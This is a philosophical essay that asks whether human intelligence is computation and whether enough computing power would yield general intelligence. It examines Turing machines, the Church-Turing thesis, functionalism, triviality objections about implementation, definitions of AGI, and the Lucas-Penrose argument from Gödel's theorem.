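# Is human intelligence computation, and would enough computation produce general intelligence?

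## Four claims and the terms they rest on

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation and that the brain carries it out. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) accept some version of the theory and predict from it that, because the brain is a physical machine, a computer could in time match a human mind and would probably go on to surpass it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stated this forecast as two hypotheses. The first is "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines." The second is that a computer able to learn as well as people do would generally surpass them, because of technological advantages such as copying itself and pooling what the copies learn.

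Bengio reports a general consensus among biologists that brains are complex machines. He argues that anyone who worked out the principles behind human intelligence should therefore be able to build a system as intelligent as we are. In his view, one can resist this conclusion only by positing a supernatural ingredient or by rejecting computational functionalism, which he describes as the view that our intelligence, and even our consciousness, reduce to causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the material that carries them out.

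This runs together several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The computation claim: human intelligence consists in computation that the brain carries out.
- The possibility claim: some program on an ordinary computer could match human general intelligence.
- The sufficiency claim: enough data and computing power, used with learning methods of the kind now known, would produce such a program.
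- The sharing claim: machines that copy and pool what they learn would rapidly outpace human learning.

Only one of these claims follows from another without further assumptions: if training would produce the program, then the program is possible. A machine might match people at every cognitive task even if brains do not compute, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Brains might also compute without anyone ever finding their program, so the sufficiency claim may be false even if the computation claim is true. And a machine could equal one person but lack any good way to merge what a thousand copies of it had learned separately.

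It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing. Bengio's hypothesis about brains concerns what is possible, but when he draws consequences from it, he restates it as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities", which is much closer to the sufficiency claim. His two escape routes also give his argument less support than it needs. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue rejects computational functionalism as he words it, without appealing to anything supernatural, and can still accept everything he wants to claim about intelligence.

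### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as the school method for long division. Following one takes no ingenuity. Mathematicians relied on this informal idea until the British mathematician Alan Turing made it exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, is to find a mechanical test of whether a logical formula is provable; Turing showed that there is none.) He reduced the work of a person calculating on paper to a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a device that scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

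Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It needs four states, and it starts in state 1 on a blank tape:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The gaps are deliberate. Turing kept every second square free for rough notes, which more complicated machines need.

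A number or a function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, with no limit on time or tape. Pi is computable, digit by digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that most real numbers are not computable because all the Turing machine programs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, whereas Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are far more real numbers than counting numbers.

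A problem counts as computable if some method would eventually solve it, however long that takes. For example, a clerk can test whether a formula of elementary logic is true in every case by writing out a row for each combination of true and false among its variables. This method always works, but a formula with 100 variables needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, which nobody could finish writing. Computer scientists call a problem tractable only if the time and memory needed to solve it grow slowly enough with its size to be feasible.

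Turing then used the fact that a machine's table is itself a string of symbols. In his numerical code, the four lines above become a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. He described a machine that reads another machine's coded table from its tape, looks up each line as needed, and prints whatever the other machine would have printed. This universal Turing machine contains the logical idea of the programmable computer, which is that one device can do every job if its instructions are changed. A laptop is universal in the same sense, within the limits of its memory.

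Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can reproduce the behaviour of any "discrete state machine", meaning one that jumps from one definite state to another. He was describing a hypothetical computer, since the one then running at Manchester could store only about 165,000 binary digits. He also conceded that strictly speaking there are no discrete state machines, because everything moves continuously. This can be ignored for a light switch, but it may affect whether a computer can reproduce the behaviour of a brain.

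According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell and others thought that universality could explain flexibility, supposedly the hallmark of general intelligence. That conclusion seems hasty, because a universal machine can run any program it is given but does not find the program, and working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

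### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church published a quite different definition of the computable functions, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's. The Church-Turing thesis is the further claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by an effective method. An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow it with paper and pencil, without any insight. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did such work for a living, and the thesis is about what these people could calculate.

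The Church-Turing thesis doesn't limit what machines in general can compute. A Turing machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over the next, then a quarter, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. It could then determine whether any given Turing machine ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in general. It would write 0 for "no", simulate the given machine, and change the 0 to 1 if that machine halted. After two seconds, the right answer would be on the tape. Presumably nobody will ever build such a machine, but the obstacle would be physical. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every actual physical system to any desired accuracy also depends on the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers that question open.

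People nevertheless quote the Church-Turing thesis as if it were about minds. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presents it as the assertion that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. The philosopher John Searle, who opposed computationalism, wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating the brain on a digital computer follows trivially from the thesis. Gualtiero Piccinini, who writes on the philosophy of computation, recounts in The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that he found the claim that, if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes" in his own entry in a 2006 encyclopedia. The inference is valid only if mental processes are already computations of the kind Turing described. That is the computation claim, or something very close to it, so anyone who uses the thesis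 to support the claim is assuming what they set out to prove.

### How computation became a theory of mind

In the seventeenth century, before the mathematics of computation existed, Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a physical mechanism could perform (Colombo 2026, *Computational Theory of Mind*). The modern theory starts with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 treated the neuron as a logic gate. Their idealized neuron fires when enough of its inputs are active. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if both must be active for it to fire, and "or" if one is enough. Connected together, such neurons form a circuit.

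Philosophers came to the idea in the 1960s through Hilary Putnam. At the time, some identified a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, and others with a type of brain state. Putnam proposed functionalism, the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning its relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. On this view, states of different materials can fill the same role, so a silicon-based Martian could be in pain. Putnam modelled the roles on the states in a machine table, but made the transitions probabilistic instead of fixed.

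Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that such a table has only finitely many states, while a person can in principle have indefinitely many thoughts. They added that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a connection that a list of unstructured states doesn't explain. Fodor's own version, from 1975, addresses both points with a language of thought, in which the mind stores sentence-like symbols with reusable parts and transforms them by rule.

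Fodor also distinguished computationalism, the claim that mental processes are computations, from functionalism, the claim that mental states are defined by their roles. A philosopher can hold either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that computationalists mean their claim literally but need not think that the brain is programmable, since most Turing machines are not programmable either. By 2001 Fodor had become less confident, arguing that computation explains perception and other peripheral processes but not central ones such as reasoning, where anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else. Colombo still describes the computational theory as the main, though contentious, paradigm in cognitive science.

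### Neural networks and training

Connectionism, the chief alternative to Fodor's version, uses networks of neuron-like units instead of inner sentences. Today's AI systems descend from it. In an artificial neural network, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The weights are adjustable and store what the network has learned. A large system has billions of them.

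Training uses examples to correct the weights. Suppose a unit has a single weight of 0.5 and should output 3 when its input is 2. It outputs 1, so its error is 2 and its squared error is 4. We can use calculus to find that raising the weight reduces the error. Raising it slightly, to 0.9, changes the output to 1.8 and lowers the squared error to 1.44. For a whole network, the gradient is the list of small changes to all the weights that would most reduce the error on some data, and training repeats this adjustment an enormous number of times. A language model's training examples are stretches of text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next.

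No engineer writes the program that training produces. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted to admit machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had built them by largely experimental methods. A trained network is still a program, since it runs on digital hardware and a Turing machine could carry out every step. Gradient descent is one way to search for programs, and a program that matches human intelligence could exist even if that search never found it.

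### Performance, understanding and consciousness

The possibility claim concerns what a machine can do, a focus that also goes back to Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He considered it a strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

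A system might give the right answers without understanding what they mean. Searle tried to show this with his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who handles Chinese symbols by following rules. Block similarly argued that certain possible machines would pass Turing's test without coming close to genuine thought. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a separate question. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not equate machine with brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

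He seems to have been right about that, at least for questions of performance. A simulated chess player can win a game, even though, as critics point out, a simulated storm does not get anyone wet. If intelligence resembles chess in this respect, the objection that a computer lacks understanding or consciousness does not refute the possibility claim unless the critic can also show that a system without them must eventually fail at some task.

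### What counts as general intelligence

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine with the full range of human abilities, but they disagree about what that range includes. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The possibility claim needs this definition, though it is hard to test whether a system meets it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a measurable standard, under which an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people and convert the results into a score, with 100 per cent as AGI. This approach seems overdue, since *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes AI researchers debating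 general intelligence with little attention to the long literature on measuring it in humans.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The choice of definition affects what a critic can prove. If machines need far more examples than people do to learn anything new, that nearly refutes any claim to have built AGI when AGI is defined by speed of adaptation. When AGI is defined by a battery of tests, it matters only to the extent that some test measures learning. The paper also objects that no system with finite resources could perform at or above human level across a truly broad range of tasks. This objection may defeat a definition that requires mastery of everything, but it doesn't rule out matching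 people, whose resources are also finite.

Even a fixed set of tests leaves room for dispute, because someone has to decide whether strengths may make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) handles this with a family of averages governed by a number p:

M_p = ((x₁^p + ... + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at lower values of p, uneven scores reduce the result more. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of about 90. The result drops to 63 as p approaches 0, and to 9 at p = −1.

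Real systems have had uneven profiles like this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems tested in 2024 and 2025 were highly proficient in knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The memory deficit shows that such a system is not AGI if the definition requires the whole profile, but only lowers its score if strengths can compensate. The paper also finds that the definition by human tests leaves out acting on one's own initiative, and leaves unclear whether answering when prompted is enough. Until someone settles that, the objection that a machine never sets its own goals does not affect its score.

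## When a physical system counts as computing

Turing defined computation for an imaginary machine with an endless tape, but the claim that human intelligence is computation is about a physical object, the brain. His definition doesn't specify what a physical system must do to carry out a computation. Philosophers call the relation between the system and the computation "implementation", and how informative the claim is depends on the account of implementation it assumes. On a very loose account, rocks compute too, so we would learn nothing about intelligence from the claim that brains compute. Computationalists also disagree about which kind of computation to look for in a brain.

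### Symbols, networks and spikes

Classical computationalism is based on Fodor's language of thought, in which the rules for transforming symbols depend only on the symbols' form, roughly the neural counterpart of spelling. For example, a mechanism can take the beliefs that methane is a greenhouse gas and that greenhouse gases cause global warming, match the part they share, and join the rest to produce the belief that methane causes global warming. It can do this without any access to what methane is. Logicians can choose such rules so that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, and engineers can build machines that follow them. For Fodor, this explained how a purely physical process could be rational. Classical computationalists don't take Turing's machine as a literal model of the brain, since they allow parallel processing, chance and a finite memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia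 of Philosophy, they lack a well-confirmed theory of how neurons carry out this kind of computation.

Connectionist models do without inner sentences. In them, a thought is a pattern of activity across many units, and no single unit has to stand for anything we have a word for. These networks work better than classical models when they are damaged or their input is noisy. They are also more like brains, though only loosely, since real neurons send discrete pulses and most artificial units pass on continuous numbers. The two approaches are compatible, because a laptop can run a neural network and a neural network can implement a Turing-style machine. Some connectionists therefore see the network as the way a brain processes symbols, while others want a theory without symbols.

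Gualtiero Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a kind of its own. Digital computation works on strings of discrete units such as 0s and 1s, while analog computation works on quantities that vary continuously. A neuron's pulses, or spikes, are all-or-nothing, like digital units, but their effect on the next neuron usually depends on their rate and timing, which vary by degrees. A train of spikes is therefore neither a string of digits nor a smooth signal.

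Some researchers call what the brain does computation in a broad, "generic" sense. *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo and Piccinini, 2023) explains that generic computation covers any system that performs mathematical operations on variables to get outputs suitably related to the inputs. The claim that the brain computes is easier to defend in this sense. But Turing's results are about digital computation, so someone who accepts the claim only in the generic sense needs a further argument that a digital computer could do what the brain does.

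### Why believe that the brain computes

Nobody has a proof that the mind computes. Computationalists argue that computation explains certain facts better than anything else on offer.

One such fact is the link between thoughts like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which Block and Fodor had raised against Putnam. If thoughts have reusable parts, a thinker who can combine them one way can also combine them the other way. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this systematicity to argue against connectionism, claiming that a network has it only if it implements a symbol system. Some connectionists replied that networks can be systematic without implementing a symbol system, and others that Fodor and Pylyshyn had exaggerated how systematic thought is, especially in animals. Colombo and Piccinini consider the dispute unresolved. If they are right, systematicity is better evidence for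 computation in general than for the language of thought in particular.

Computational models have also done well in psychology and neuroscience. In 1995 Read Montague and colleagues modelled how a honeybee chooses flowers. The bee keeps an estimate of how much nectar each colour yields and corrects it after each visit. In the simplest version of such a rule,

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected).

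Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. A bee that expects 2 units of nectar from blue flowers and gets 5 has made an error of 3, so its estimate rises to 2.3. In mammals, certain neurons that release dopamine behave as if they signaled the bracketed term. They fire in bursts when a reward exceeds expectations, pause when it falls short, and keep firing at their usual rate when it matches them.

Climate models also fit their data, but we don't conclude from this that the atmosphere is computing. Colombo and Piccinini point out that neuroscientists, by contrast, present the error calculation as something the circuit itself does. This is more than a modelling choice only if a quantity in the equation is actually present in the tissue, and the dopamine recordings are fairly good evidence that one is. However, the recordings cover only one circuit, and dopamine has other functions too.

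Putnam's silicon Martian illustrates a further argument, based on multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can be in the same kind of mental state. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) reconstruct his reasoning in *From Maps to Metabolism*, different hardware can run the same Turing machine, different organisms can share a psychological state, and the best explanation of both facts is that the machine specifies the state. The evidence about organisms is the weak point, because an imagined Martian doesn't show that physically different organisms actually share psychological states. Colombo reports that critics doubt whether mental states are multiply realisable, and if they are not, that counts against computationalism, which entails that they could be.

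Computation requires what philosophers call medium independence, which is a stronger condition than multiple realisability. Circulating blood is multiply realisable because many kinds of pump could do it, but they all have to work on blood. In a computation, the material the mechanism works on can also vary, as long as it has enough distinguishable states.

Colombo and Piccinini also count the success of AI as evidence for computationalism. That success supports the possibility claim much more directly than the computation claim, since a machine may do a task differently from the brain.

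### How a rock could run any program

The triviality objection, in its strongest version, runs as follows:

1. A physical system implements a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the computational steps.
2. For every ordinary physical system and every computation in a very broad class, such a mapping exists.
3. So every ordinary physical system implements every computation in that class.
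4. So if intelligence consists in implementing one of these computations, rocks are intelligent, and saying that the brain implements it does not set the brain apart from a rock.

Premise 1 is the simple mapping account, which goes back to Putnam's early work. He set out to prove premise 2 in 1988, after turning against the theory he founded.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof in detail. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows each. One example uses an automaton that only alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumed that the rock's total physical state never repeats, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it. Here s1 is the range of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 is the range in the second minute,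 and so on.

| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | C |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | D |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | E |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | C |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | D |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | E |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | C |

We can define one physical state as "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and another as "being in s2, s4 or s6". The rock alternates between them, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The last column groups the same seven minutes differently and yields an automaton that cycles through three states, although nothing about the rock has changed. Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude these groupings, so he does not object that "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a real state.

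Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, and that the wall is therefore running WordStar. He gave less argument than Putnam but concluded more broadly that whether something computes depends on how somebody interprets it.

Putnam extended his proof to automata with inputs and outputs. The result is weaker for these automata, because a rock does not respond to typed input. It shows only that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs also has the right inner states. He concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviourism", one of the views he had meant it to replace.

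### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that the mapping must support counterfactuals, meaning statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's rock went through the right sequence once. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that appears nowhere in the table. Most automata also have states that a given run never visits. If the rules take such a state X to Y, then the rock would have to go to Y if it were in X, but Putnam's construction doesn't assign any physical state to X.

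The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simpler example, a rock warming in the morning sun. We can label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. But in the evening, the same rock at the same temperature would cool. The rock goes from "state 0" to "state 1" because the sun heats it, not because it was in "state 0".

Chalmers goes on to show that this is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and radioactive decay might provide it. The dial is a part that stays in whichever position someone sets it, and might be a mark on the surface. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we map them to X, Y and whatever comes next. The counterfactual now holds, because if the dial had been at 2, the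 rock would have gone from X to Y. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, and Chalmers thinks that most physical systems have both.

His solution is to require more structure. The computation's states must have parts, each part must correspond to a separate component of the physical system, and the components must affect one another in the pattern the rules specify. A machine with ten on-off parts has 1,024 combinations, and the rules must hold starting from every one of them, including those that never occur. A clock and a dial are not enough, because nothing in the rock corresponds to the seventh part switching on whenever the second and third are on.

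In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by falling back on the weaker claim that, over a finite time, any open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually goes through. This may be a problem for the view that consciousness depends on the run alone. But intelligence is an ability, and an ability depends largely on what a system would do in other circumstances. For example, a rock whose states match the trace of one chess game could not respond to a different opening move.

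Even on Chalmers's account, nearly everything implements some computation, if only that of an automaton with a single state. He considers this harmless because it doesn't follow that a rock implements any interesting computation. Others think an account of computation shouldn't count rocks as computing at all.

### Mechanisms with the function of computing

Piccinini and the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski exclude rocks by appealing to functions. They define a mechanism as an organised set of parts that each have a function, like the parts of a digestive system. A mechanism computes if its functions include processing a variable by a rule that depends only on differences in that variable, not on what the variable is made of. A rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions, and a stomach doesn't because it has to work on food. On this view, Colombo says, brains compute if one of their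 biological functions is to manipulate properties such as the rate or timing of spikes according to an algorithm.

The mechanistic account makes sense of mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, we want to say that it got the sum wrong. We can say so on this account because the calculator has failed to do what it is for, whereas a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function.

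A calculator's designer decides what its function is. For brains, some mechanists define a part's function by natural selection and learning, as whatever earlier parts of that kind did that explains why they persisted. Others define it as what the part now contributes to the organism's survival and other goals. On either view, the function is supposed to exist whether or not anyone observes it. Colombo and Piccinini admit that philosophers still dispute whether computing is a function of brains and not of stomachs, and whether biological functions are definite enough to fix which computation a brain performs.

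Neal Anderson and Piccinini exclude the rock in another way, by requiring that knowing the physical state tell you no more about the course of the computation than knowing the computational state does. The sun-warmed rock fails because its exact temperature reveals whether it is at the first 0 or the second. Fodor and others hold that computation requires representation, which also excludes the rock, since its states are not about anything. But this raises the unsolved problem of what makes a state about something, and Turing's definition doesn't seem to require representation. Schweizer instead keeps the simple mapping account and argues that the version of computationalism it threatens was never worth accepting.

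### Is it an AND gate or an OR gate?

Bishop and Nasuto argue that the mechanistic account narrows the choice of computational description without removing it, because someone still has to decide which physical differences count as different states, where the system begins and ends, and which physical change corresponds to which computational step. They say natural selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive but does not determine which computation those mechanisms perform. They are arguing mainly against machine consciousness, and they build on what Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction fallacy, the mistake of treating a description of a physical process as if it were the process.

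Their example is an electronic gate with two inputs. It outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

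A gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, computes AND if 5 volts means true. If 0 volts means true, the same gate computes OR, because one true input is enough to make the output true.

Bishop and Nasuto are right that we can't determine which function the gate computes by measuring the gate alone. But this example supports their argument much less than Putnam's rock would have. If we relabel all the wires together, we get two functions. If we label each wire separately, we still get only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, because one row of the truth table always has a different output from the other three. No labelling makes the gate compute "exactly one input is true", which is true in two rows and false in the other two. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that fewer readings fit as a system becomes more complex,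 though they maintain that the choice of labels always matters.

On both readings, the output is high only when both inputs are high. If the output is connected to a lock that opens at 5 volts, the door opens only when both switches are at 5 volts, whatever the engineer calls the gate. A mechanist can say that the gate computes this pattern and that the labels "true" and "false" are optional. Much the same applies to another of their examples, a chess program that an artist uses to control a strip of coloured lamps. The program's purpose depends on its users, but how its states follow one another does not.

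How we group physical states causes more trouble than how we label them. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argues that one system can implement several automata at once. For example, a gate with three voltage levels could output high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes OR if we count the middle level as high and AND if we count it as low, even though "high" means true in both cases. Both mappings support counterfactuals. One could choose between them by looking at what the output drives. If the next component switches on at the middle level, then middle counts as high for that component. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that this moves the boundary of the system, which is one of the choices they leave to an observer. But in an animal, the chain of components ends in muscles and glands, and it is hard to believe that an observer decides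 what makes a muscle contract.

They also argue more generally that if a brain and a chip perform the same computation, then the computation is an abstract type that both belong to, and that it takes an observer to say what belongs to it. The same reasoning would make roundness depend on an observer. Being spherical is an abstract type that a ball and a planet share, yet both would be round even if nobody had ever compared them. The gate example supports the modest conclusion that the physical facts may leave open which of several related computations a system performs, but not their much stronger statement that "Computation does not happen in nature".

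### Describing a system and finding that it computes

An astronomer's program can predict where Mars will be next year, but Mars does not compute its path. A computation describes a system if the program's states correspond to the system's states as accurately as we need. To count as computing, the system must itself have parts that process variables according to a rule, and on the mechanistic account, doing so must also be part of their function. Saying that the tides compute their height from the Moon's position adds nothing to saying that the Moon's gravity raises them.

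The computation claim requires the stronger notion, because it is the claim that the brain achieves intelligence by computing. A program that fitted the brain only as the astronomer's program fits Mars would not show this. So if Bishop and Nasuto are right, the computation claim is false, or at best true relative to an observer. The dispute does not affect the sufficiency and sharing claims, because they are about digital computers, which people design and use for computing.

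The possibility claim needs only the weaker notion. Suppose a program could model a person's brain well enough to predict what that person would say and do, including in situations that have never come up. A computer running it, with suitable inputs and outputs, could then give the same answers, whether or not the brain had been computing anything. The possibility claim requires even less, since a program might match people without modelling a brain. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find a human ability that no program could match, and showing that brains do not compute would not be enough.

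## Gödel's theorem and the limits of machines

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no program could match human mathematical ability, because for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can establish but the machine cannot. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later built a more elaborate argument on the same theorem. Almost all logicians think both arguments fail, though they disagree about which step is wrong.

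### How to build an unprovable sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a machine could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unproved. This result, his first incompleteness theorem, rules out a mathematical "theory of everything" (Wolchover, 2026, *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*).

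Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number as well. A calculation can check whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, so a formula of arithmetic can express this relation between the two numbers.

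He then made a sentence refer to itself. Let A(x) be this formula, in which x marks a blank for a number:

*No number codes a proof of the sentence we get by putting x into the blank of formula number x.*

A(x) has its own number, say m. If we put m into the blank, we get A(m), which is true exactly when the system has no proof of the sentence formed by putting m into the blank of formula number m. Formula number m is A(x), so that sentence is A(m) itself. A(m), the system's Gödel sentence, is therefore true exactly when the system does not prove it.

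If the system proved its Gödel sentence, it could also check that proof by calculation, and so prove that the Gödel sentence has a proof. That amounts to proving the Gödel sentence's negation. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove its Gödel sentence, which makes the sentence true.

The system can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if this system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem, and it is a serious problem for Lucas's argument.

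### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine has a finite number of initial assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person can see that this Gödel sentence is true.
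4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas presents the argument as a game. His opponent, who believes the mind is a machine, names a definite machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence as a new axiom, but this creates a second machine with its own Gödel sentence. Building in a rule that adds Gödel sentences endlessly doesn't help either, because the enlarged system is still incomplete.

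Turing had anticipated the argument in 1950. He replied that people make mistakes too, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that a person doesn't need to beat them all, because the issue is whether any single machine could equal a mind. He conceded that machines would outdo people in many respects, and that the question on which they fail is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question".

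If Lucas is right, both the computation claim and the possibility claim are false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Gödel's proof shows that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To go beyond what the machine can prove, a person must also know that the machine's system is consistent, which premise 3 assumes.

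The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how strong an assumption premise 3 is. Suppose a machine reasons from the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could disprove it, so the system would be inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So to see that this machine's Gödel sentence is true, a person has to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody knew that until November 2026, although the machine's axioms are easy to write down and every number theorist would have understood them.

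Lucas spent a good part of his paper on the problem of consistency. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, and premise 2 doesn't apply to it. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it and won't assert just anything. He also thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since we have to assume it to think at all.

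This gives us some reason to trust ourselves, but much less than premise 3 requires. As Lucas admits, the everyday way of reasoning about sets turned out to be inconsistent, even though it had seemed obvious to people who thought hard about it. A machine could also contradict itself occasionally without deriving every sentence, if it drew only some of the consequences of what it accepted, as people do. And if informal grounds are good enough for us, a machine could use them too. Lucas objects that a machine which takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine, "the old machine with a 'new part' added". But people also change when they learn something, and we don't usually say that they have become different minds.

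In his reply *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but nobody would infer from this that other people's minds are different in kind from his.

### Machines that make mistakes and change their minds

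Machines that guess and correct themselves face a limit, as infallible theorem-provers do under Gödel's theorem. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally accepts statements it cannot prove and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that this machine still follows definite rules, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for it too, though he did not describe its limit quite correctly.

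A machine could accept every claim of the form "all whole numbers pass this test", provided that each number can be tested by calculation. It would then test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraw the claim if a number failed. Every Gödel sentence has this form, because it is a claim that no number codes a certain proof. The machine would therefore accept the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never withdraw it. It would also accept some false claims, but would withdraw each one when it reached a number that failed the test. It would eventually be right about every claim of this form, which is impossible for a machine that never withdraws a claim, but it could not tell when it had finished correcting itself.

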